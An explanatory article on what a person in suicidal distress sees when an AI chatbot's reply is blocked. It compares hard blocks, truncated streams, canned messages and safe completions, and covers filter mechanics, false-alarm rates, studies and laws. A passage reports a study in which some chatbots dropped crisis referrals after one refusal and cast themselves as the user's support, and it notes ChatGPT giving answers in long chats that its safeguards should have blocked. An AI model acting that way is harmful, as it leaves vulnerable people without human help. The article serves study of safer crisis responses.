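# What a person in distress should see when an AI response is blocked

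## What a block is and the four things a person may see

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use a language model to write replies to typed messages. The companies that make them add safety measures that sometimes block a reply, meaning they stop the chatbot from giving the answer it would otherwise have given. A block on a request about hacking or copyright may only annoy the user. If the user has just written about suicide or self-harm, the message shown in place of the answer matters much more.

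People in that position are a small share of users, but there are many of them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week, though only some of them run into a block. By September 2026, ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

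### Where an answer can stop

An AI model produces a reply in small pieces, and most apps show each piece as it arrives. Engineers call this streaming. A reply can stop at four points between the moment a person presses "send" and the moment the last word appears on the screen.

The earliest block comes from a safety filter on the user's message. This filter, or classifier, is a separate program that scores text for risk. Anthropic describes its own as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. Google's instructions for developers who build on Gemini distinguish between blocking a message before it reaches the model and holding back an answer the model has already written. In the first case, the model never writes a reply.

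If the message does get through, the model may decline to answer it. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and the refusal appears in the same place and typeface as any other reply. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. ChatGPT can now also draw on short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It may therefore refuse a question that looks ordinary because of something the person wrote in a different chat.

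Another filter can check the answer as it appears and cut it off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says the developer's software then receives a refusal marker, a category and a one-line explanation. OpenAI also runs classifiers that block answers that go against the model's training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in.

The last of the four is a limit on the account or on use, which does not depend on any particular answer. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, and its reviewers can ban people who are planning to harm others. Claude can also end a conversation in rare, extreme cases. This feature came out of Anthropic's exploratory work on the welfare of its models, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates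 Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*.

Usage limits that have no safety purpose can also block a response to someone in crisis. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, an article for CrisisTalk, Hepburn describes telling Claude in early 2025 that she was suicidal and needed help right away. She had used up her message allowance, and the screen showed that the limit would last until 1 pm and that she might be able to continue with another model. One test of one product cannot show how often this happens, but even perfectly tuned safety filters would not prevent it. Hepburn argues that a chatbot should have a response ready for a mental health emergency even when the person has run out of messages.

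Who writes the message a person sees depends on where the answer stopped. The model writes its own refusals. When a filter steps in, the notice has to be written beforehand, often by the app's developer rather than the company that made the model or anyone who works on suicide prevention. Anthropic advises developers to create user-friendly messages for these moments and leaves the wording to them. It also recommends sending the refused request to another of its models, in which case the person may never learn that a filter acted. The same stop can therefore look quite different in two apps that run on the same model.

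### The four outcomes

In a **hard block**, the system withholds the answer and the person sees only a short refusal or an error, with no offer of help. Google's *Safety settings* describes a blocked request as failing and returning none of the blocked content, and its sample error advises the developer to "modify your input and retry". Google's testing tool shows only "Content blocked". (The adjustable filters are off by default in recent Gemini models.) A programmer can use the advice to modify the input, but showing it to someone in despair would amount to asking them to phrase their despair differently.

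A model can produce a hard block too, by writing only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, rated that exact reply to a person who says they want to hurt someone else as a minor issue, less serious than a violation. OpenAI preferred a reply that suggests talking to someone.

A **truncated stream** is an answer that the system stopped or removed while it was appearing word by word. A **canned message** is text written in advance and shown whatever the person said. It usually names a crisis line, such as 988 (call or text) in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

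A **safe completion** is a reply in which the model leaves out the harmful part and helps with the rest. The term comes from OpenAI, which introduced the approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* contrasts it with earlier training, under which a model either complied in full or refused. Its example is a technical question about setting off fireworks. The older model treated the question as innocent and supplied every figure. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. OpenAI has since described using the same approach in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the model should refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with care.

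The edge between a safe completion and a canned message is not sharp. The 2025 *Model Spec* included a sample reply to someone asking for a way to die. It declines, expresses sympathy, recommends a trusted person, a professional or a crisis line, and closes with an offer to listen. OpenAI meant this as a pattern for the model to follow, but a model that gave the same paragraphs to everyone would in effect be showing a canned message. (The wording is also a dated example: in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised the document around five values.)

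Suppose someone writes, "I've felt hopeless for months and nothing is going to change. Tell me how to end my life." This message and the four screens below are invented to illustrate the differences.

| Outcome | What appears on the screen | What the person learns | What they can do next | Does the chat continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | The system will not answer. They get no reason and no place to turn. | Rephrase, try another service or close the app. | The text box may still work, but the screen does not invite another message. |
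| Truncated stream | "I'm so sorry. Months of feeling like this would wear anyone down, and I want to". Then the text stops or vanishes. | A reply had begun and something cut it off. They may conclude that their own words were the cause. | Ask again, or guess at the rest. | Uncertain. The app may have to discard the last message first. |
| Canned message | "If you are thinking about suicide, help is available. In the US, call or text 988 at any time." | A crisis line exists, and this is how to reach it. | Contact the line or ignore the notice. | It depends on the product. The text may replace the reply or stand beside one. |
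| Safe completion | "I'm so sorry it has been this bad for so long. I won't help you end your life, but I'd like to hear what these months have been like. Are you in danger right now? If so, please call emergency services, or call or text 988 in the US. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?" | What the chatbot will not do, where to find people who can help, and that they can keep talking. | Answer the questions, contact the line or turn to someone nearby. | Yes, within limits. |

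If they work as intended, all four screens withhold the same instructions, so the choice between them depends on the rest of the reply. But a company cannot be equally sure that each one will work as intended. It can check a canned message once with clinicians and know what every user will read. A safe completion cannot be checked this way because the model writes a new one each time, and it leads to a further exchange in which the model may do worse.

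The uncertainty about whether the chat continues has a technical cause. Anthropic tells developers that after a filter cuts off an answer, they should remove or rephrase the message that triggered it, or clear the conversation history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If the person in the example then writes "please, I'm scared", an app that has followed this advice would send the model those words without the message about ending their life, and perhaps without anything before it.

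To the user, the bottom row of the table can also feel closer to the top row than the table suggests. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how people seeking mental health support experience refusals. It deliberately defines a refusal broadly, as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the person could expect in that setting. This includes both hard refusals and safe completions that steer towards another topic. The paper also divides the experience into several phases, from what the person expected of the chatbot beforehand, through the wording of the refusal and the referral, to what happened afterwards. A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat, which the user must then do themselves. In a hand-over, the system itself brings in another person, for instance by transferring the chat to a counsellor or alerting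 a trusted contact.

### Screens that combine them

Products usually combine more than one row of the table. On Claude.ai, when a classifier detects signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, the site shows a banner with crisis resources while the model goes on replying. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. Its helplines vary with the user's location, and it may link to a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up. Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, Claude should stay supportive and encourage the person to connect with other people. The person therefore sees a canned message and, if they asked for something the model should not provide, a safe completion next to it.

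Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Claude in March 2026 and found that the arrangement worked. When testers signalled self-harm, crisis resources appeared with an option to call or text 988 directly from the chat. Claude held its position when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

A banner can also appear when the system has withheld nothing. Anthropic's protocol covers people who ask how to help a friend, and fiction with suicide as a major theme, so some people who see the banner will not be at risk. Anthropic says it accepts these false alarms because it would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. Users can dismiss the banner, and once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. If the person's state worsens during that time, any new referral has to come from the model's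 reply.

### The clinical terms

Companies tend to write about "suicide and self-harm" as one thing, but clinicians draw finer distinctions, often using the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicide risk.

Passive suicidal thoughts are a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself. Active suicidal thoughts are thoughts of killing oneself. In the copy of the scale that Monterey County, California, publishes, the question about active thoughts is "Have you actually had any thoughts of killing yourself?" These thoughts may stay general or extend to a method and then a plan. Intent, which can be partial, is the wish to die as a result of an act or the resolve to act on suicidal thoughts. Under the definitions used by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a potentially self-injurious act is a suicide attempt if the person had any wish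 to die from it, even if no injury followed.

Self-harm without suicidal intent is a separate category. McCullumsmith (2015) quotes the question used to identify it, which is whether the person acted purely for other reasons, such as to relieve stress or feel better. She also notes that the scale's definition of suicidal behaviour is much broader than the judgement of intent that American psychiatric guidelines call for, so two careful clinicians could label the same event differently. Someone who injures themselves to cope, and does not want to die, may find a chatbot's suicide hotline notice irrelevant.

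*Suicidal Ideation*, a medical reference article, places passive thoughts, active planning and behaviour on one spectrum. It cites US government figures for 2021, when 12.3 million adults had suicidal thoughts, 3.5 million made a plan, 1.7 million attempted suicide and 48,183 people died by suicide. Most people with suicidal thoughts did not attempt suicide that year. People do not always move along the spectrum in order, and some attempt suicide without reporting earlier thoughts.

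The invented message suggests active thoughts but gives no hint of a plan, and it doesn't show how strong the intent is or whether the person is alone. A counsellor would ask about these things, which a hard block cannot do. A canned message could include a question but could not respond to the answer. A safe completion can ask and respond, though it is far from obvious what a chatbot should do with the answer, since it cannot go and sit with the person.

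John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hepburn that chatbots usually send a suicidal person elsewhere, and in early 2025 he did not think language models were ready to handle people in crisis. By contrast, Hepburn recounts a 2024 podcast interview in which Alex Cardinell, founder of the AI companion app Nomi, wanted the companion to stay in character when a user mentioned self-harm and to work out for itself what would help. Casey Newton, one of the hosts, called that priority "kind of absurd" and wanted the company to intervene. Cardinell's approach involves no block. A company that decides its chatbot must not supply certain things to a person in distress still has to choose whether the chatbot should stop there and direct the person to human help or continue in a limited way.

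## How safety filters stop an answer, and how often they stop the wrong one

Whichever approach a company takes, its software must first detect that someone may be in danger, while an answer is being sent to the screen. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes one version of this process for customers of Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

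When a person presses "send", the app passes the conversation to Azure. Classifiers rate the newest message as safe, low, medium or high for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In Microsoft's sample set-up, only a medium or high rating triggers a block, though customers can change that threshold. If the message is blocked, the request fails and the app receives an error that includes the words "Please modify your prompt and retry."

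Microsoft defines the self-harm category as language about physical actions meant to hurt one's body or kill oneself. That definition covers both a person's description of their own plans and a request for instructions, so the category alone can't separate them. The severity score may separate some of these cases.

If the message passes, the model starts writing its answer, which the classifiers also score. When the filter is down or too slow, Azure sends the answer unchecked, with a note in the data that the developer's software can look for. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

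### Checking text before or after it appears

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways Azure can check a streamed answer. By default, Azure collects the text in a buffer and releases it in chunks, each only after it has passed the filter, so the person sees the reply arrive in bursts. If a chunk fails, the reply stops at the end of the previous chunk, which may be in the middle of a sentence.

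Azure's other mode, the asynchronous filter, sends each piece of text to the screen immediately and checks it afterwards. This removes the delay, but the person may see unsafe text before the filter stops it. Microsoft guarantees only that the stop signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage.

The 1,000-character gap holds nearly 190 words, based on the average of about 5.3 characters per word in the simulated messages that *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used to test crisis filters. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 47 seconds to read them. The invented safe completion in the earlier table has about 280 characters, so three replies of that length would fit in the gap.

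How much the person has read when the signal comes depends on how fast the app displays text. If the app keeps to reading pace, they have read everything shown. If the model produces 20 words a second, the 1,000 characters appear in about nine seconds, enough time to read fewer than 40 words. (Both speeds are assumptions; Microsoft gives the window in characters, not seconds.) What the app does after the signal therefore matters more with a fast model. If the app leaves the text in place, the person can read the rest. Microsoft recommends that developers consider removing text already shown. If they do remove it, a person several sentences into a reply watches it disappear, including any part that was kind and harmless.

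Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants. In 2024 only customers with special approval could turn on the asynchronous filter, but now all customers can. A developer could reasonably classify a role-play app as a creative tool, but people in distress use role-play apps too.

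A developer can prevent most answers from cutting off partway by turning streaming off. Azure then normally returns none of a blocked answer, although it may occasionally return part of a long one. The app could keep streaming on until a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. After that, the person would wait a little longer for each response, but would normally see either a complete reply or a complete replacement message.

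### What a refusal signal leaves on the screen

Anthropic's version gives the person even less to read by default. Developers reach its models through an API, the connection over which an app and a model exchange text. When a filter blocks an answer, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". In September 2025 Anthropic told developers, "No additional refusal message is included", and developers still have to supply the wording themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also tells developers to discard any half-written answer.

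The refusal signal reaches the app as a successful response, not an error, so an app that shows "Something went wrong" after an error may show nothing after a refusal.

Suppose a filter stops the reply to the person in the earlier example, who has felt hopeless for months, and the developer has written no code to handle a blocked reply. If the filter stops the reply before the first word, the person sees an empty speech bubble or no bubble. If it stops the reply later, the text ends at "I want to". The screen shows no explanation and no crisis line. The person might blame the connection and write "are you there?" The app sends that message along with the earlier conversation, including the message that triggered the filter, so the filter is likely to stop this reply too. Even a request for a helpline number would get no answer until the app removed or changed the earlier message, or the person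 thought to start a new chat.

Anthropic's sample code prevents this by clearing the whole conversation history, though the person's messages may still be on the screen. To keep the essential fact, developers could instead rephrase the message that triggered the filter, for instance as a note that the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts. They would have to test whether the note gets past the filter.

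### Where self-harm fits among the categories

The developer also needs to know when to show a crisis line, and the category in Anthropic's refusal signal is little help with that. Four categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A fifth, "general_harms", covers any other area of the usage policy, and some refusals have no category. Because self-harm has no category of its own, a refusal after a suicidal message would presumably be labeled "general_harms" or have no label, and the app could not tell it from a refusal over something unrelated. The explanation might be more specific, but Anthropic warns that the wording can change and that software should display the text, not search it. Azure, by contrast, reports self-harm by name with a severity rating, so an app can choose its message accordingly.

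Claude has other safeguards against self-harm, such as the banner on Anthropic's site and the model's refusals. It is unclear how often, if ever, a filter on the API stops a reply about self-harm.

A developer can also have a second model answer after a refusal. In the simplest set-up, the API passes the request to whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands. Developers can instead choose up to three models themselves. When the filter stops a streamed answer part-way, the second model receives the text so far and continues it in the same stream. The person would see a pause after "I want to", and then the rest of the sentence. If the second model is overloaded, the app gets the refusal. After a successful switch, the API sends later messages in that conversation directly to the second model for about an hour.

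On the API, this retry is off until the developer sets it up. In Anthropic's own apps, it is on by default for the Fable models, and the person sees a notice and the name of the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If the person has turned switching off, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or send it to another model. Anthropic lists cybersecurity, biology, copying the model and AI development as the reasons for a switch.

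For someone in distress, having a second model answer is probably the gentlest of these outcomes. But Anthropic explains the choice of model in terms of capability and misuse, and being worse at writing malware does not make a model better at talking with someone who wants to die.

### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic warns that harmless requests can also trigger the general category. It charges developers for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms, so it does not charge for these refusals in the general category. Suicide risk is also difficult to filter for because it is rare.

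OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that both figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

Take a million users, of whom 1,500 show such signs. Assume a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It catches 1,425 people and misses 75. It also flags 9,985 people who show no such signs. Of the 11,410 people flagged, about one in eight is at risk. In general,

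share of alarms that are true = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of people at risk, s the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake.

| What the filter scores | Assumed false-alarm rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, 0.15% at risk | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
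| Users, 0.15% at risk | 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| Messages, 0.05% with signs of risk | 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Messages, 0.05% with signs of risk | 0.1% | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |

Detecting more of the people at risk hardly makes a filter's flags more accurate. If a filter caught every person at risk but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, only 13 per cent of the people it flagged would be at risk. Nearly all the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. OpenAI gives the example of a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

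A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per user is also harder to reach than it sounds, because a filter usually scores every message. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has nearly a 5 per cent chance of at least one. With a 1 per cent chance per message, that rises to about 40 per cent. (This treats the errors as independent. In practice they would probably cluster on people who write about dark subjects, such as novelists or nurses.)

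If a company makes its filter less sensitive, the filter will miss more people in distress. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its filter had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Unless the classifier itself improves, a threshold that catches more of this content will also cause more false alarms.

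The calculation counts everyone without explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as a false alarm. Some of them will have passive suicidal thoughts or be in distress for other reasons, and may be glad of a helpline number.

### What filters have achieved in tests

The rates in that sum are assumed. Nelson and colleagues measured actual rates by comparing a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work, with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. One test set held 1,800 simulated messages, half of which signalled a crisis, including suicide, abuse and psychosis. The other held 794 messages on suicide and self-harm from a public NVIDIA collection. Clinicians checked the labels in both. The last column gives the researchers' projection for a service where 0.5 per cent of messages signal a crisis.

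| Filter | Crises caught (simulated / NVIDIA set) | False alarms (simulated / NVIDIA set) | Share of alarms that would be true (simulated / NVIDIA set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% / 98.2% | 0.8% / 14.1% | 38.3% / 3.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% / 88.2% | 0.1% / 10.1% | 67.8% / 4.2% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% / 90.7% | 24.4% / 11.4% | 1.5% / 3.8% |

Verily's false alarms rose from under 1 per cent on the simulated set to 14 per cent on the NVIDIA set. The harmless messages in the simulated set were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Those in the NVIDIA set came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, so they were probably much harder to distinguish from one. A general chatbot mostly receives harmless messages that are easy to classify, but a block tends to matter most to people whose messages are harder to judge.

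OpenAI's filter scored low on the simulated set partly because the set included crises the filter was not designed to detect. For suicide alone, it caught 67.5 per cent, while Verily's caught 94.4 per cent. Nelson and colleagues concluded that even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to act without human review. They tested only single messages and expect performance to drop in longer conversations.

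*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety filter had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 were genuine, the filter caught only 85 per cent of the genuine cases in this group, well short of the 95 per cent assumed above.

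In 77 of the 80 cases the filter missed, the model gave crisis resources in its reply. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In another conversation, a user devised a private code of shapes and colours for their thoughts and level of risk, and the filter did not react when they later used only the code.

In a random sample of 600 conversations, the AI judge flagged 11, and clinicians confirmed a real risk in six of them. The judge wrongly flagged only about 0.8 per cent of the conversations without a real risk, but because only about 1 per cent of all the conversations contained one, nearly half of its flags were false alarms.

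### When experts disagree about the label

All these rates assume that somebody knows the right answer. *Between Help and Harm*, a study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues published in JMIR Mental Health in 2026, tested that assumption by having four experts sort 206 messages. The experts had backgrounds in psychology, mental health practice and lived experience. The categories were suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking and no crisis.

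Any two of the experts chose the same label about 66 per cent of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. GPT-4o mini, the best of three AI models, agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another, averaging 0.645 against 0.553 on a similar scale.

The experts disagreed mostly about whether a message showed a crisis at all. When one expert had labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. For messages labelled risk-taking, this happened 36 per cent of the time. The experts seldom confused the remaining categories, which include suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so this disagreement is less of a problem for a filter that looks only for suicide risk. If a filter looked for "distress" in general, clinicians would disagree about whether many of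 its alarms were false.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini label a further 2,046 messages, and it labelled 18.6 per cent of them as suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT is 0.05 per cent of messages. The sample came from collections about mental health, so its labels can't mirror prevalence on a general chatbot, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their overall spread mirrors real-world prevalence. A classifier that does well on this sample could still raise mostly false alarms on ChatGPT, because such messages are much rarer there.

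### The banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot service OpenAI launched in January 2026, showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases. The banner reads "Help is available" and links to the 988 line.

The researchers wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms, and the other added normal test results and vital signs. The researchers ran each of the 14 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 224 replies. The banner never appeared for ten of the 14 versions.

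The figure of four makes the product look better than it was, because it counts any case in which the banner appeared at least once. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared in all 16 runs of two cases, seven runs of a third and two runs of the fourth, which is 41 of 224 replies, or 18 per cent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "paradoxically inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The counts support this only weakly. By the supplement's grouping, the banner appeared in 17 per cent of replies to people with active thoughts and a method, 24 per cent of replies to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6 per cent of replies to those with passive thoughts. The 24 per cent figure comes from a single scenario,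 about a person whose antidepressants had failed.

The evidence that the banner was erratic is much stronger. A 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind saw the banner in all 16 runs when he described only his symptoms, but in none when his message also included normal blood results. For the person whose antidepressants had failed, adding test results instead increased the number of runs with the banner from seven to 16.

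The test took place over three days in January 2026, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. The prompts were also unusual in telling ChatGPT Health to use only the information given, ask no questions and pick one of four levels of urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this exam-like format helped produce the study's main result, on medical emergencies. The format may have affected the banner as well, since a prompt laid out like a lab report does not look much like a message from someone in distress. According to Medical Brief, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

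In every run, with or without the banner, the 27-year-old got advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. As with Ash, the model's reply provided some of the help that the filter had failed to provide, which is an argument against relying on a banner alone.

### Writing for both readers

The writer of a block message cannot know who will read it. At the one-in-eight rate, one of every eight readers is in danger, and the other seven may be writing a crime novel, worrying about a friend or joking about an exam. A message that tells readers they are in crisis will be wrong for most of them. An empty bubble or a bare refusal is no better for the seven, who still lose a legitimate answer, and it gives the person in danger no help.

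A conditional message avoids much of this. It might read: "If you're thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 in the US at any time. If I've misunderstood, tell me and we can carry on." The person in danger gets the number without having to prove anything, and the novelist can correct the mistake in one line. The message would also work, a little awkwardly, in an app that cannot tell which category of harm triggered the filter.

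The more a step burdens the person, the more certain the company should be before taking it. A novelist who is shown a banner by mistake can glance at it and dismiss it. But if a service with a billion weekly users alerted a trusted contact after every alarm, the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about ten million mistaken alerts a week.

The app must also be able to continue the conversation if it offers to. If it has not dealt with the message that set off the filter, the person may type "no, I really do need to talk" and see the next reply stop too.

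## The case for stopping and passing the person to human help

People who say a chatbot should stop want it to give no help with suicide and to use its next message to direct the person to human help. They rarely ask for a bare refusal or an empty speech bubble.

Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now and has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside called for "hard stops on encouraging harm" and on language that romanticises suicide, such as "going home". She thinks a chatbot should never advise on suicide methods, because keeping people away from the method they have in mind is among the most effective ways to prevent suicide. When a user tries to set the chatbot up as a therapist, she wants it to say that it is a machine and ask who in their life they could talk to.

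In her hard stop, the chatbot keeps talking while it brings in a person, rather than blocking the conversation. For someone in acute crisis, she suggests the words "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", an offer to connect them with 988, and some ways to lower their stress while they are on the line.

The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, takes a stricter line on suicide methods. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* extends the rule to role play and hypothetical questions: "Systems should interrupt and redirect to real-world help every time." The letter wants companies to hard-code their suicide protocols and provide a "warm hand-off" to crisis services, which means connecting the person directly instead of just giving out a number. It also criticises platforms that respond to young people showing signs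 of risk by "abandoning or shutting them out."

### Four reasons to stop

A chatbot has only the person's words to go on and can't act outside the chat. Whiteside describes an acute suicidal crisis as an altered state in which people see only one way out, though they are unlikely to feel as strongly a few days or even a few hours later. In those hours, the most important help may be somebody who can sit with the person or put the means of suicide out of reach.

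But stopping takes judgement too. Whiteside wants the chatbot to first work out whether someone is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and then match its reply to the urgency. If a chatbot can't judge risk from text, it can't do this reliably either. The better argument for stopping is that a chatbot usually does less harm by wrongly sending someone to a crisis line than by wrongly deciding it can handle the crisis itself.

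The second reason is that a company can check fixed text in advance, and the text stays the same however long the chat runs. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Fixed text can still fail to appear, as ChatGPT Health's banner did in most of the test replies described earlier.

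Another worry is that the chatbot will become the person's main support. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but they varied widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept repeating it through all ten.

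The chatbots that gave up sooner on recommending outside help were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation was strong (−0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking), but it comes from scripted conversations without real people, so it cannot show that anyone came to depend on a chatbot. Chatbots that kept recommending help did not always check on the user's safety. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. The Claude models rarely recommended outside help after a refusal but asked about safety in nearly every reply.

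The last reason is accountability, because a regulator can check whether a crisis number appeared on the screen far more easily than whether a freely written reply was kind, safe and sensible. But a company can follow a rule that only requires showing the number while doing very little to help, and most of the laws passed so far have this weakness.

### From a phone number to another person

Under the weaker version of this view, a referral such as a crisis-line number is enough, while the stronger version requires a hand-over to another person. OpenAI now has two features of the second kind.

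OpenAI lets a parent link their account to their teen's, with the teen's permission, but the parent doesn't normally see the conversations. According to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI may notify parents in rare cases where its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teen.

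The other is for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

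heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI launched the trusted contact feature in May 2026 and offers it in most countries, but only on personal accounts. Human review is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, while Whiteside is worried about the next ten minutes. OpenAI rightly presents the alert as an addition to helplines.

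Two governments have gone further and required contact with another person. On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, which requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, and companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

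China considered a more drastic rule. The draft, described in Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), would have required template replies to signs of distress and a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it requires calming content and encouragement to seek help when a user shows extreme emotions. If life is at risk, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The summary includes no requirement for a human takeover.

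### What California requires

Most American laws adopt the weaker version. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This applies to adults as well as minors.

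The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, tools used only for work such as research or technical help, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. Whether it covers ChatGPT is less clear. An analysis written for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. However, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it may cover general assistants even if companionship is not their main purpose. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*,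 reported that technology firms were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

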